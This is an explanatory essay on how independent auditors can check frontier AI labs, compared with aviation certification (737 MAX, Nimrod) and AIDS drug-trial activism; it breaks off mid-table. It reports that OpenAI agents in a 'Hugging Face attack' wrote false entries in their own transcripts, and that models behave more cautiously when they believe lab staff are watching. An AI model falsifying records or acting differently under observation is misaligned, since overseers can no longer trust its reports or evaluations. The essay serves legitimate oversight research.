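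The Accord also had no dates until the White House published some on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later, so a company may hire its auditor before it has written the standards the auditor is supposed to apply. There is no deadline for the auditor to finish, and the pledges are still voluntary.

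### What OpenAI's assessors agreed to

OpenAI named four assessors on November 16, more than six weeks before the deadline, and presented the arrangement as a way to meet its commitments under the Accord. The terms below come from the assessors' announcements and from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes OpenAI's descriptions at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
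|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
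| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one set of terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access during the assessment. In return, Transluce can report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI can request redactions, but a committee of its foundation's board will receive the full report.

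This is more access than most evaluators have ever had, but less than Altman promised, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but he too thought the pilot fell short of the September pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

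The rules on talking to staff are the most worrying part. OpenAI has a list of employees whom Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction keeps one person's mistake or grudge out of a public report, and Apollo can disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. But after Tomek Korbak's dismissal, an employee with a serious worry would know that the company will find out about the conversation, and many will presumably keep quiet.

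Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before the model was finished, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it. It added that some of the worst risks may come from a company's own use of a model before release. Embedding is supposed to let outside evaluators examine models during that period. Under Transluce's terms, the board committee will learn what the evaluators find about internal-only models, but the evaluators can't publish those results.

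By December 4, Apollo's pilot also showed signs of trouble. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Nightingale researchers warned Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. If Apollo reports finding no attempts at subversion, readers will need to know whether it could have found any. They probably will, because Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain its limits publicly as an essential part of the deal.

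### Why so few people qualify

AI experts were moving into industry long before the search for independent auditors began. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that about 70% of people with new AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Over roughly the same period, industry's share of the largest AI models rose from about a tenth to nearly all. These figures predate the current boom, but they help explain where people learned to test frontier models. People get good at this by working with the newest models, and most of that work happens inside the companies.

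Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. Desai adds that an audit requires both technical evaluators' knowledge of how models behave and assurance professionals' knowledge of how to check a company's controls and the evidence for them. People with one skill don't necessarily have the other. An accountant could confirm that the invented developer Larkspur has a written procedure for testing its virology model without noticing that the model had only one try per question.

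A crude estimate suggests that auditing all six Accord companies would take about 180 people, a small number compared with the AI companies' own workforces. Apollo is using six people for four months to examine four claims about one kind of risk at one company. Keeping a team of that size in all six companies all year would take 36 people. If biology, cybersecurity, product safeguards and the security of the models themselves each needed a similar team, the total would be 180.

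Andrew Freedman and Gillian Hadfield (2026) also think the number is manageable. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, they argue that METR, Apollo, the biosecurity group SecureBio, cybersecurity firms and large audit firms already have much of the expertise, but that there is no system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. They are probably right that more demand would attract more people. But they consider only expertise, and the pool is much smaller if auditors must also be independent.

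Suppose, using invented numbers, that 400 people could do this work well and 280 of them work for frontier developers. If a third of the other 120 recently left a developer or are discussing a job with one, 80 remain. If a quarter of those 80 have a spouse, a close friend or a large donor with a stake in a developer, 60 people are left for 180 jobs, before any company uses its right to reject someone. This example shows why nearly every real evaluator has some conflict that a critic can point to.

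A rule that bars recent employees of any developer would exclude 40 people in this example. Barring people only from reviewing their former employer would let most of the 40 evaluate the other five companies. This narrower rule would miss some subtler problems, such as loyalty to the industry in general or a grudge against a former employer's rival, but it seems like the better choice while experts are this scarce.

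The cost of computing also limits independent auditing. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators roughly $400,000 of model use, which most nonprofits would struggle to pay for. An evaluator that refuses a developer's money may therefore still rely on the developer's computers.

Developers can also buy the expertise outright. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire examines models' internals, which outside evaluators typically can't do, as the Future of Life Institute (2026) has complained. But Mowshowitz thought its role in the pilot looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. An evaluator worth $5 billion to the company it assesses may be honest, but calling it independent would require a good deal of explanation.

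### How independent is METR?

METR is a good test case for how much independence is possible, because it has worked with more developers than most evaluators and has attracted the most scrutiny. It does well on some of the five parts of independence (money, careers, personal ties, access and publication) and badly on others.

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, an Axios article, reports that METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs, a stricter policy than the forum's letter requires. Critics therefore look at its donors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that much of the forum's membership grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Some White House officials share this suspicion. Bak-Coleman has strong views of his own,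 and calls claims that AI is about to destroy humanity "crank claims".

Donors could bias an evaluator in either direction. One who fears extinction might like alarming findings, while one who owns shares in an AI company might prefer reassuring ones. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. That criticism is fair, and the forum could easily address it by requiring disclosure. As for alarmism, METR agreed with Anthropic's low estimates of risk in all three of its reviews up to May 2026, which one wouldn't expect from an organization trying to frighten people.

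Careers are harder to separate. Axios reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. Such hires give an evaluator people who know how Anthropic works, and METR could keep them away from Anthropic's reports for a year or two. Bak-Coleman worries more about evaluators leaving for AI companies. His example is an evaluator who is offered a job at four times his salary by the company he is evaluating. He says AEF-1's employment check misses pending job offers, recent employment and past consulting. OpenAI's protocols for its November pilot include a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. How much the protocols help will depend on how long the periods are and whether the rules cover offers as well as jobs.

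The personal tie that drew the most attention involves the Hugging Face investigation. Curi reports that one of its lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended.

METR and Redwood published their report on August 26, and Axios covered Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI foundation's board on September 9. If the appointment did come after the investigation, none of the investigators had a spouse on the board while they were investigating the company. That doesn't show the tie was harmless, because board appointments usually take more than two weeks to arrange, and the Axios article doesn't report when OpenAI first approached Christiano. However, the investigators publicly contradicted OpenAI's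 account, and little in their report suggests that anyone was protecting the company.

The tie matters more now because METR is one of OpenAI's four assessors, and a committee of the same foundation's board receives Transluce's unredacted findings and hears Transluce's disputes with OpenAI. A reviewer in this position would probably have to step aside under Anthropic's criteria for external reviewers, which exclude anyone with family ties to people at the company. METR could adopt the same rule and keep its work at OpenAI, since it has other staff.

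Access is METR's weakest point, and METR can do little about it because any developer that has let it in can refuse next time. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address this, and no rule for evaluators could, because the company controls access. Still, OpenAI invited METR back in November after a report that embarrassed the company, and this time METR may choose what to look for within the training run. The invitation is weak evidence that METR can publish harsh findings without losing access, but it is more evidence than METR had before.

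METR has gained more freedom to publish. Developers had a general veto over its early reviews but only a right of redaction in the most recent one. Overall, METR seems fairly independent in its funding and in what it is willing to say, much less so in its personal and professional ties, and hardly at all in its access. An outsider deciding how much to trust a METR report should look most closely at what the developer allowed METR to examine.

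### The case for relying on insiders

In response, AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the AI research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluate what models can do. A White House official said that "these people are not 12-year-olds" and that the companies have the most expertise and understand what the administration's voluntary framework requires.

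In a small field, some people will be married to each other, have worked together or share funders. If the rules excluded everyone with such ties, much of the work would go to people who had never trained or seriously tested a frontier model, and developers could easily mislead them. Collins found with the sapphire crystals that people learn some skills only through personal contact. An evaluator who used to work at OpenAI may know which internal log to ask for, and can be more useful than one with no conflicts who doesn't know the log exists.

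The argument justifies hiring former insiders as evaluators, but not leaving the evaluation to the companies. The official was talking about what companies know, while the dispute is about what they have reason to say. In August, OpenAI knew more about the Hugging Face attack than anyone else, yet it gave a simpler account of the agents' motive than the transcripts supported. The official also said the companies could throttle their own models if they thought the situation was so dire. They could, but each fears that a rival would carry on, which was part of Coxon's complaint.

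Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review one another's models, which would provide expertise without self-assessment. Competitors have the skill and a strong motive to find faults, but they also have motives to exaggerate them and to learn as much as possible about a rival's methods in the process. Some people told Axios that such reviews were unlikely because the competition is so fierce. A limited version might work better. For example, a rival could rerun one agreed test on a released model, and an evaluator could judge any disagreement.

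### Embedding, grading and licensing

The three main proposals address different obstacles, so the choice depends on which obstacle matters most. Embedding evaluators with staff-level access does the most to reduce unequal information. Chiodo thinks access to people matters more than access to files, because an auditor with a million documents and nobody to explain them "can't get anything done". The missing Slack messages and the list of approved interviewees therefore remove much of embedding's advantage over sending auditors a large folder of documents.

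But embedding auditors may worsen the shortage of independent people. Chiodo worries that auditors who get a badge and a desk and go for drinks with the staff on Fridays will find it hard to criticize their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law who also directs a consultancy, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the teams every few months would reduce this risk, but each new team would need time to get to know the company, and there are few teams to rotate.

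An embedded evaluator might also see a better-behaved model than everyone else does. Transluce reported in August that frontier models behaved differently depending on who they believed they were talking to, even when the task stayed the same. With employees of AI labs, their answers tended to be more cautious, and their reasoning longer and more critical. The effects were small on average, but they are harder to spot in newer models, which no longer mention in their written reasoning that they have recognized someone. Evaluators with employee-like access would be wise to run some of their tests as ordinary customers.

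Secrecy also remains a problem when auditors are embedded in a company. Chiodo told Krywko that a company whose first proposal reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". This seems too strong, since the forum's own letter accepts redactions for security, privacy and intellectual property, and no company could reasonably publish instructions for breaking into its systems. Edwards is more convincing when she says she expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one", which is a reason to let somebody other than the company decide what stays in. Transluce can appeal to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that is a questionable choice of referee because the foundation is the company's own.

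Grading audits would help address the problem that a company can gain prestige from the word "audit" however little the auditor checked. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Under the Accord, one company could hire a firm to spend a week confirming that its procedures exist, while another could let assessors read raw reasoning for four months. Both could truthfully say they had hired an external auditor. If each had to state its audit's level, customers and reporters could see the difference without understanding either audit.

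Grades cost little, and companies could adopt them almost immediately. But they don't add auditors, and the higher levels need the most people. A company could also mislead readers by using one model's high grade to advertise the next. Miles Brundage used to work at OpenAI and now runs an institute that exists to promote this kind of verification. His experience makes the proposal better informed, but his institute would benefit if it succeeded.

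Licensing verifiers is the only one of the three proposals meant mainly to increase the supply of auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would license Independent Verification Organizations to evaluate whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Freedman and Hadfield expect this to create a market for verification, and a profession that engineers, security researchers and auditors could join without working for a developer. Insurers, which now have no trusted outside basis for pricing catastrophic AI risk, might follow. METR's worst problem is that a company that dislikes one report can refuse the next. The law would remove that problem if it also required developers to admit the verifiers.

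A market creates its own conflict of interest, because if developers choose and pay their licensed verifiers, the lenient ones will get more business. Without bribing anyone, Larkspur could ask three firms how they would test the virology model and hire the one that planned to give it a single try. A regulator could avoid most of this by assigning verifiers to companies or paying them from a common levy. Building the profession would also take years, but the Accord companies want auditors by New Year's Eve.

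Many people who comment on these proposals would profit from them. Avani Desai, who noticed the gap in the Accord, is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses. Anyone can check her factual point by looking in the Accord for a definition of an auditor. Her recommendation that assessors should face minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation deserves more caution, because her own firm fits that description. An executive at Booz Allen, a contractor that evaluates AI for clients, told Axios that many existing evaluations leave out critical components. He may well be right, but he also has a commercial interest in selling more complete evaluations.

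The nonprofits have interests too. Several signatories of the forum's letter run organizations that would supply the embedded evaluators. One, Rajiv Dattani, signed as co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, whose joint offering with AICPA, the accountants' professional body, includes certification of AI agents. He is also on METR's board, according to Bak-Coleman. This means that almost everyone who knows enough to design an auditing system expects to work in it. That doesn't make the letter's five conditions wrong, and most of them would constrain evaluators as well as developers.

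Someone also has to decide which verifiers deserve a license. In the United States, the obvious candidate would be the Commerce Department's testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about its independence from politicians as well as companies. Such an office could issue licenses, but it would have trouble telling good verifiers from bad ones and might end up asking the developers for help.

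## Aviation: regulators and reviewers who relied on the maker

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new American airliner, but it lacks the staff and knowledge to do all the checking on its own. For decades it has let the manufacturers' own engineers do much of it on the FAA's behalf. Flying became very safe during that time. Then in 2018 and 2019, two new Boeing aircraft crashed because of software that the FAA had never properly examined.

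### How the FAA delegates

A designee is an engineer on the manufacturer's payroll who has legal authority to confirm for the FAA that part of an aircraft meets the rules. Congress first authorized this practice in the 1920s. Designees usually have 15 to 20 years' experience and work on the aircraft they assess. Under a system fully in place by 2009, the FAA authorizes a whole company, which then runs its own unit of designees.

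The FAA is meant to review new and safety-critical designs itself, but in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to government figures in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing had about 1,500 designees. The FAA office that supervised them had 42 or 45 people, by different counts, and only about half were engineers.

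Delegation saves the government money, but a bigger budget wouldn't remove the need for it. In *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009), the sociologist John Downer cites a 1989 review of the flight management system on Boeing's 747-400. The FAA delegated almost all of that review because its own staff didn't know the system well enough to say how it should be tested or to tell whether it had passed.

Even a crude test requires insider knowledge. To test whether an engine can survive a bird strike, testers fire birds into a running engine with a cannon, trying to recreate the worst possible strike. The FAA chose 200 knots. Critics wanted 250, the speed limit below 10,000 feet. The FAA replied that a faster bird would be easier on the engine, because at 200 knots each fan blade takes the heaviest slice of bird at the worst angle. The pilots' union doubted that anyone had proved this. The answer depends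 on how the blades break, which their designers know most about.

### Judging the engineers instead of the aircraft

Downer published a version of this paper in 2010 as *Trust and technology*. He argues that the FAA has turned a technical problem it can't solve into a solvable social one. No rulebook can settle whether a test was realistic enough. That takes judgment, and good judgment takes hands-on experience that only the makers' engineers have. The public has little reason to trust those engineers, because they work for the company selling the aircraft. It has some reason to trust the FAA, which knows less but is independent. So the FAA vouches for the engineers, and they vouch for the aircraft. Downer calls this second-order regulation.

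To do this well, the FAA needs to know who is careful, who cuts corners, and which teams doubt their own design, and it learns much of this from gossip. In Collins and Evans's terms, its staff need enough interactional expertise to follow the engineers' conversations, but they don't need to be able to design a wing. In 1998 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, recommended something similar. It thought the FAA would improve safety more by examining manufacturers' design teams and their integrity than by looking for faults in particular designs.

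The FAA seldom describes its work this way in public. Downer thinks the official account, in which rules and measurements settle everything, keeps citizens out of a debate they could join. Most people can form a view on whether a manufacturer's interests match those of its passengers, even though few can judge a fan blade.

He also describes a drawback of relying on a small circle of insiders, who may all define the problem the same way. Aviation engineers mostly think of a safe aircraft as one that doesn't crash. Campaigners have pointed out that most crashes are survivable and that smoke and fire kill many of the victims. They wanted smoke hoods, sprinklers and backward-facing seats. Airlines disliked the expense, and the FAA had trouble justifying these changes while it measured safety by counting crashes.

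Downer explains convincingly why regulators delegate. It is less clear that second-order regulation works when it matters most, because it depends on the regulator learning of the engineers' doubts.

### What Boeing told the FAA about MCAS

In 2011 Boeing decided to fit larger engines to its 737, a 1960s design, to compete with a new Airbus. To keep the engines clear of the ground, it mounted them higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When a sensor showed the nose too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

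Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the 737 MAX without simulator training. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring a "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, and a designee whose job was to represent the FAA agreed.

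The House committee's investigators later found several warnings and decisions inside Boeing that had not reached the people at the FAA who needed them.

| Date | Inside Boeing | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic" | Nothing, since no rule required Boeing to report it |
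| December 2015 | A designee asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS | Nothing |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds | Flight-test staff knew, but key certification engineers did not |
| June 2016 | A designee asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down at once | Nothing |

The colleague was wrong, and the simulator result was a serious warning, because federal guidance assumes that pilots react to this kind of problem within four seconds.

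A few hours after managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the committee couldn't establish whether the technical pilot knew about it.

The FAA was partly at fault for what its own engineers didn't know. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports that the agency's flight-test staff knew about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not. Those engineers didn't examine MCAS in detail until after the first crash.

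Boeing told the committee that it had hidden nothing. It said its employees had mentioned MCAS to the FAA by name many times over several years and had explicitly called it new. This seems to be true, and the committee accepted that the FAA knew MCAS existed. But a panel of aviation authorities from several countries found that the information had come in fragments, to groups that weren't talking to one another, which made it hard for anyone to see what MCAS could do. The FAA file on the MAX contained 88 "issue papers" on particular features, and none was specifically about MCAS.

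### Who assessed it

The FAA did at first keep the authority to approve two of the most important documents. One was a safety analysis of the stabilizer, which Boeing submitted in November 2016. The FAA accepted it the next month and handed final approval to Boeing. In January 2017 the FAA rejected the other, an analysis of the flight-control computer, because it needed corrections, and at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

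The FAA handed over more of the MAX's certification as the process went on. It had delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The formal risk assessments for MCAS arrived more than four years into the five-year process. FAA managers told the Transportation Department's inspector general that late submission "isn't unusual", according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020). The late arrival left little time to question the most important judgment in the assessments, which was Boeing's decision not to class an MCAS failure as catastrophic. Boeing's engineers thought one sensor was enough because of that classification.

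On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 set off MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots fought to keep the nose up. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, a faulty sensor also set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, and its language is harsh. The Department of Transportation's inspector general, who is nonpartisan, used milder language but agreed on the main facts. His 2021 report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA had still badly misunderstood MCAS. It also found that the rules did not ensure that Boeing's designees were independent enough.

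At least one designee asked the right questions years before the crashes and got bad answers from colleagues, so incompetence or corruption can't fully explain what went wrong. Designees had no obligation to pass such doubts on, and they had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the designees who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The regulator was therefore badly placed to learn what engineers thought, even though it depended on knowing.

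### What changed

The FAA let the MAX keep flying after the first crash. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency thought warning pilots would control the risk while Boeing rewrote the software. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

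The MAX was out of service for 20 months, and MCAS now compares both sensors. HSToday reports that the FAA itself decided whether the redesign met its rules, rather than delegating those decisions to Boeing. Even so, investigators for the Republican-controlled Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests. The tests measured how fast pilots respond to an MCAS failure, which the original assessment had gotten wrong.

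In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but changed the terms:

- The FAA approves each designee individually, and assigns its own advisers to stay in contact with them.
- Managers who interfere with a designee's work for the FAA break the law.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.
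- The FAA must check a maker's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings that depend on them.
- Manufacturers' employees gain whistleblower protection.

Most of these rules would have helped with MCAS, and none requires the FAA to understand an aircraft as well as Boeing does. They make it harder for a designee's concerns to stay inside Boeing. OpenAI's limits on whom Apollo Research can interview have the opposite effect.

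The inspector general was concerned that, even after the reform, the FAA still relied on manufacturers to say which changes to an aircraft were significant (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). Two of his 14 recommendations remain listed as open, including one to update the rule on how to treat new technology in an old design.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because Boeing had delivered the plane without the bolts meant to hold it in place. The failure was in manufacturing, which the 2020 law mostly did not address. Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* calls it ominous that such a simple and preventable mistake could endanger an airliner. The FAA evidently still sees no alternative to delegation. In September 2025 it again let Boeing issue safety certificates for some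 newly built aircraft, every other week.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The danger had been part of the design for decades, but reviewers had missed it in a safety review of the aircraft completed the year before.

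The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to find out why. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), is still one of the most detailed accounts of how a safety case can fail. The Ministry of Defence had commissioned the Nimrod's safety case from BAE Systems, the successor to the company that built the aircraft. BAE was supposed to identify every serious hazard and show that each was under control, but it left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". At the handover meetings, it gave the ministry the impression that the work was complete.

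The ministry's independent adviser was QinetiQ, a defense technology company that had been part of the ministry until 2001. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to important meetings and endorsed the safety case without reading BAE's reports. The ministry's own team had given the project to someone fairly junior and didn't read the reports carefully. Each of the three organizations could be reassured by the involvement of the other two.

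Haddon-Cave thought a competent safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the crash. He blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believe an aircraft is safe will treat the argument for its safety as paperwork. He wanted safety cases to be shorter, easier to understand, and written by insiders who were close to the aircraft. His recommendations led to a new military aviation regulator in 2010.

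QinetiQ's failure is a problem for anyone who hopes that independent review will solve the problem with AI companies' safety claims. QinetiQ was formally independent of BAE, since it did not make the Nimrod and its client was the ministry, but it didn't do the work. METR, which questioned Anthropic closely, looks much better by this standard. Some of the audits promised under the White House Accord could easily look worse.

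### Why airliners became reliable anyway

The best defense of delegation is the safety record. Downer (2017), in *Book Review*, recalls that there were 51 fatal commercial crashes in 1929, roughly one for every million miles flown. From 2010 to 2018, when designees were already doing most of the certification work, American airlines carried billions of passengers, one of whom died in an accident. Government auditors who looked at accidents from 1982 to 1991 attributed only 12.5% of those with a known cause to the aircraft's design or systems. In 2004 they called the designee system "not only appropriate but indispensable".

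Manufacturers also have strong reasons of their own to build safe aircraft. After a string of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, the public stopped trusting the DC-10. Airlines canceled their options to buy it, few of them bought its well-regarded successor, and its maker eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds this argument credible but incomplete. If self-interest were enough, certification would be unnecessary. But a manufacturer's survival may depend on one new model, and the pressure to finish it on time can outweigh a danger that may never materialize.

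Aviation's safety record also doesn't show that delegation made flying safer. Woodlock, a sociologist of law, notes that some scholars see no direct link between that record and regulation of any kind, although the more common view is that regulation helped.

Downer offers a different explanation in a later work, *The Aviation Paradox* (2017). Regulators want the failure of a critical system to cause a catastrophe no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test for that, because ten aircraft flying day and night would need more than 11,000 years to accumulate a billion hours. Calculations depend on assumptions that nobody can test thoroughly either. Downer therefore argues that predictions of a new airliner's reliability can't work in principle, and yet they turn out to be accurate.

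Downer's solution, which he develops at length in *Rational accidents* (2023), is that engineers mostly learn how reliable an airliner is from the ones already flying. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours each accumulates 15 million hours a year. When something breaks, investigators find out why and the makers fix it on every aircraft. The makers change the next model as little as they can, so most of what they learned still applies. Much of this knowledge came from crashes. Downer doubts that the method can work for nuclear reactors, for example, because there are far fewer of them and they differ more from one another.

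If he is right, delegation worked partly because designees were usually assessing something familiar. It was most dangerous when a new feature was mistaken for an old one. MCAS was mistaken for an old feature because Boeing called it an addition to speed trim, on an aircraft whose earlier versions had been flying for half a century. The Nimrod's long service similarly made its reviewers less curious about the hot pipe.

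### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI developers already use an argument familiar from aircraft certification, that an earlier model's record is evidence about a new one. The 737 MAX was the twelfth variant of the original 737, and the FAA concentrated on what had changed. Anthropic likewise relied on Fable 5's record when it compared Claude Opus 5 with that model. This is reasonable if the new model really is similar, but an aircraft engineer can list the parts that changed, while a new AI model may have learned something its developer hasn't noticed. Fable 5 had also been public for only weeks, compared with 50 years of flight for the 737.

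AI models accumulate use so quickly that common faults show up within days, but developers replace them too soon to learn much about rare disasters. Developers also don't limit changes to keep old evidence relevant, and competition gives them strong reasons not to. Long experience with slowly changing designs is probably the most important thing that aviation has and AI lacks. It would also be the hardest to acquire, because regulators can't mandate 50 years of experience.

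Crash investigation would be easier to copy. The US National Transportation Safety Board is separate from the FAA, so it can criticize the regulator as well as the manufacturer, and it can compel people to hand over evidence. It still needs the manufacturer's help. Boeing's engineers routinely assist its investigators with facts, but the board keeps them out of its analysis of the cause. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not compel OpenAI to hand over anything. Some people want a federal investigator for AI, and California already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The evidence may be less trustworthy than in aviation, though. A crash can destroy a flight recorder, but investigators don't expect the autopilot to have falsified it, whereas some of OpenAI's agents wrote false entries in their own transcripts.

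The FAA also wrote its own standards, such as the speed of the bird in bird-strike tests, after decades of argument with manufacturers, pilots and airlines. Frontier developers still set their own capability thresholds. The Accord's minimum standards are a start, but they concern companies' internal controls, so they may not limit how dangerous a model can be.

AI developers have more freedom than Boeing had. Boeing's designees used authority delegated by the FAA, which could take it back and did so for the redesigned MAX. AI developers don't need approval from any American regulator to release a frontier model, so there is no delegated authority to take back. The employees who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold answer only to their company.

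Congress could still borrow some of the 2020 reforms without first building an AI regulator as large as the FAA. It could require developers to report serious internal doubts about a safety claim, and make it illegal to pressure the people who assess one. Suppose a tester at Larkspur, the invented developer, had asked whether the model's virology score was low only because it had no search tools, and a colleague had replied that tools would make no difference. The reporting rule would require Larkspur to disclose both the question and the answer, and an official who knew little virology could then ask for the test to be rerun with search tools.

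## Patients and farmers who challenged the experts

In the late 1980s, AIDS activists got American medical researchers to change how they tested new drugs, although most of the activists had no scientific training. At about the same time, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, sheep farmers in the north of England spotted mistakes in government scientists' advice and experiments, but the scientists ignored the farmers' criticisms. Both groups knew things the experts needed to know, but the activists also had leverage, because nobody can run a drug trial without patients.

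### Learning the language

At first the activists mostly wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, to approve AIDS drugs faster. Then they realized that faster approval would do little good if there were few drugs to approve, so they turned to the trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). More than 1,000 people protested at FDA headquarters in 1988, and another large crowd protested at the NIH in 1990. Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, observes that such protests made officials pay attention but were a poor way to criticize the design of a particular trial, so the activists had to learn the science.

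Mark Harrington was writing film scripts when he joined ACT UP, the best-known AIDS protest group. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein, an activist in San Francisco, took home a foot-high stack of papers from her first meeting and couldn't understand them at first. After about ten readings, she decided that medicine was a subculture like surfing, with its own "lingo". Activists often started with the written plan for one drug trial and worked backward to learn how the drug acted, how the virus copied itself and which committees ran the system.

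The activists made mistakes. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled that Harrington's first talk to researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but he later considered Harrington an important contributor. Epstein found that once activists could discuss the science, researchers felt bound by their professional norms to consider the arguments on their merits, even when the speaker, like Lein, had a mohawk and seven earrings in one ear.

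The leading activists were also unusually well placed to do this. They were mostly white, middle-class and well educated, and gay communities already had political organizations, newspapers, and members who were doctors and scientists. Patients with another disease might not have succeeded with the same effort.

### The fight over "clean data"

Many researchers wanted "clean data," so they preferred volunteers who resembled one another and took no other drugs. Terry Sutton, an activist, was going blind from a viral eye infection. He couldn't join a trial of a drug that might have saved his sight, because he had already tried a different one. His roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible. "You only get to be a pure subject once," Sutton said shortly before he died.

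Epstein (1996), in *Impure Science*, describes several such disputes.

| Researchers' practice | Activists' objection | Result |
|---|---|---|
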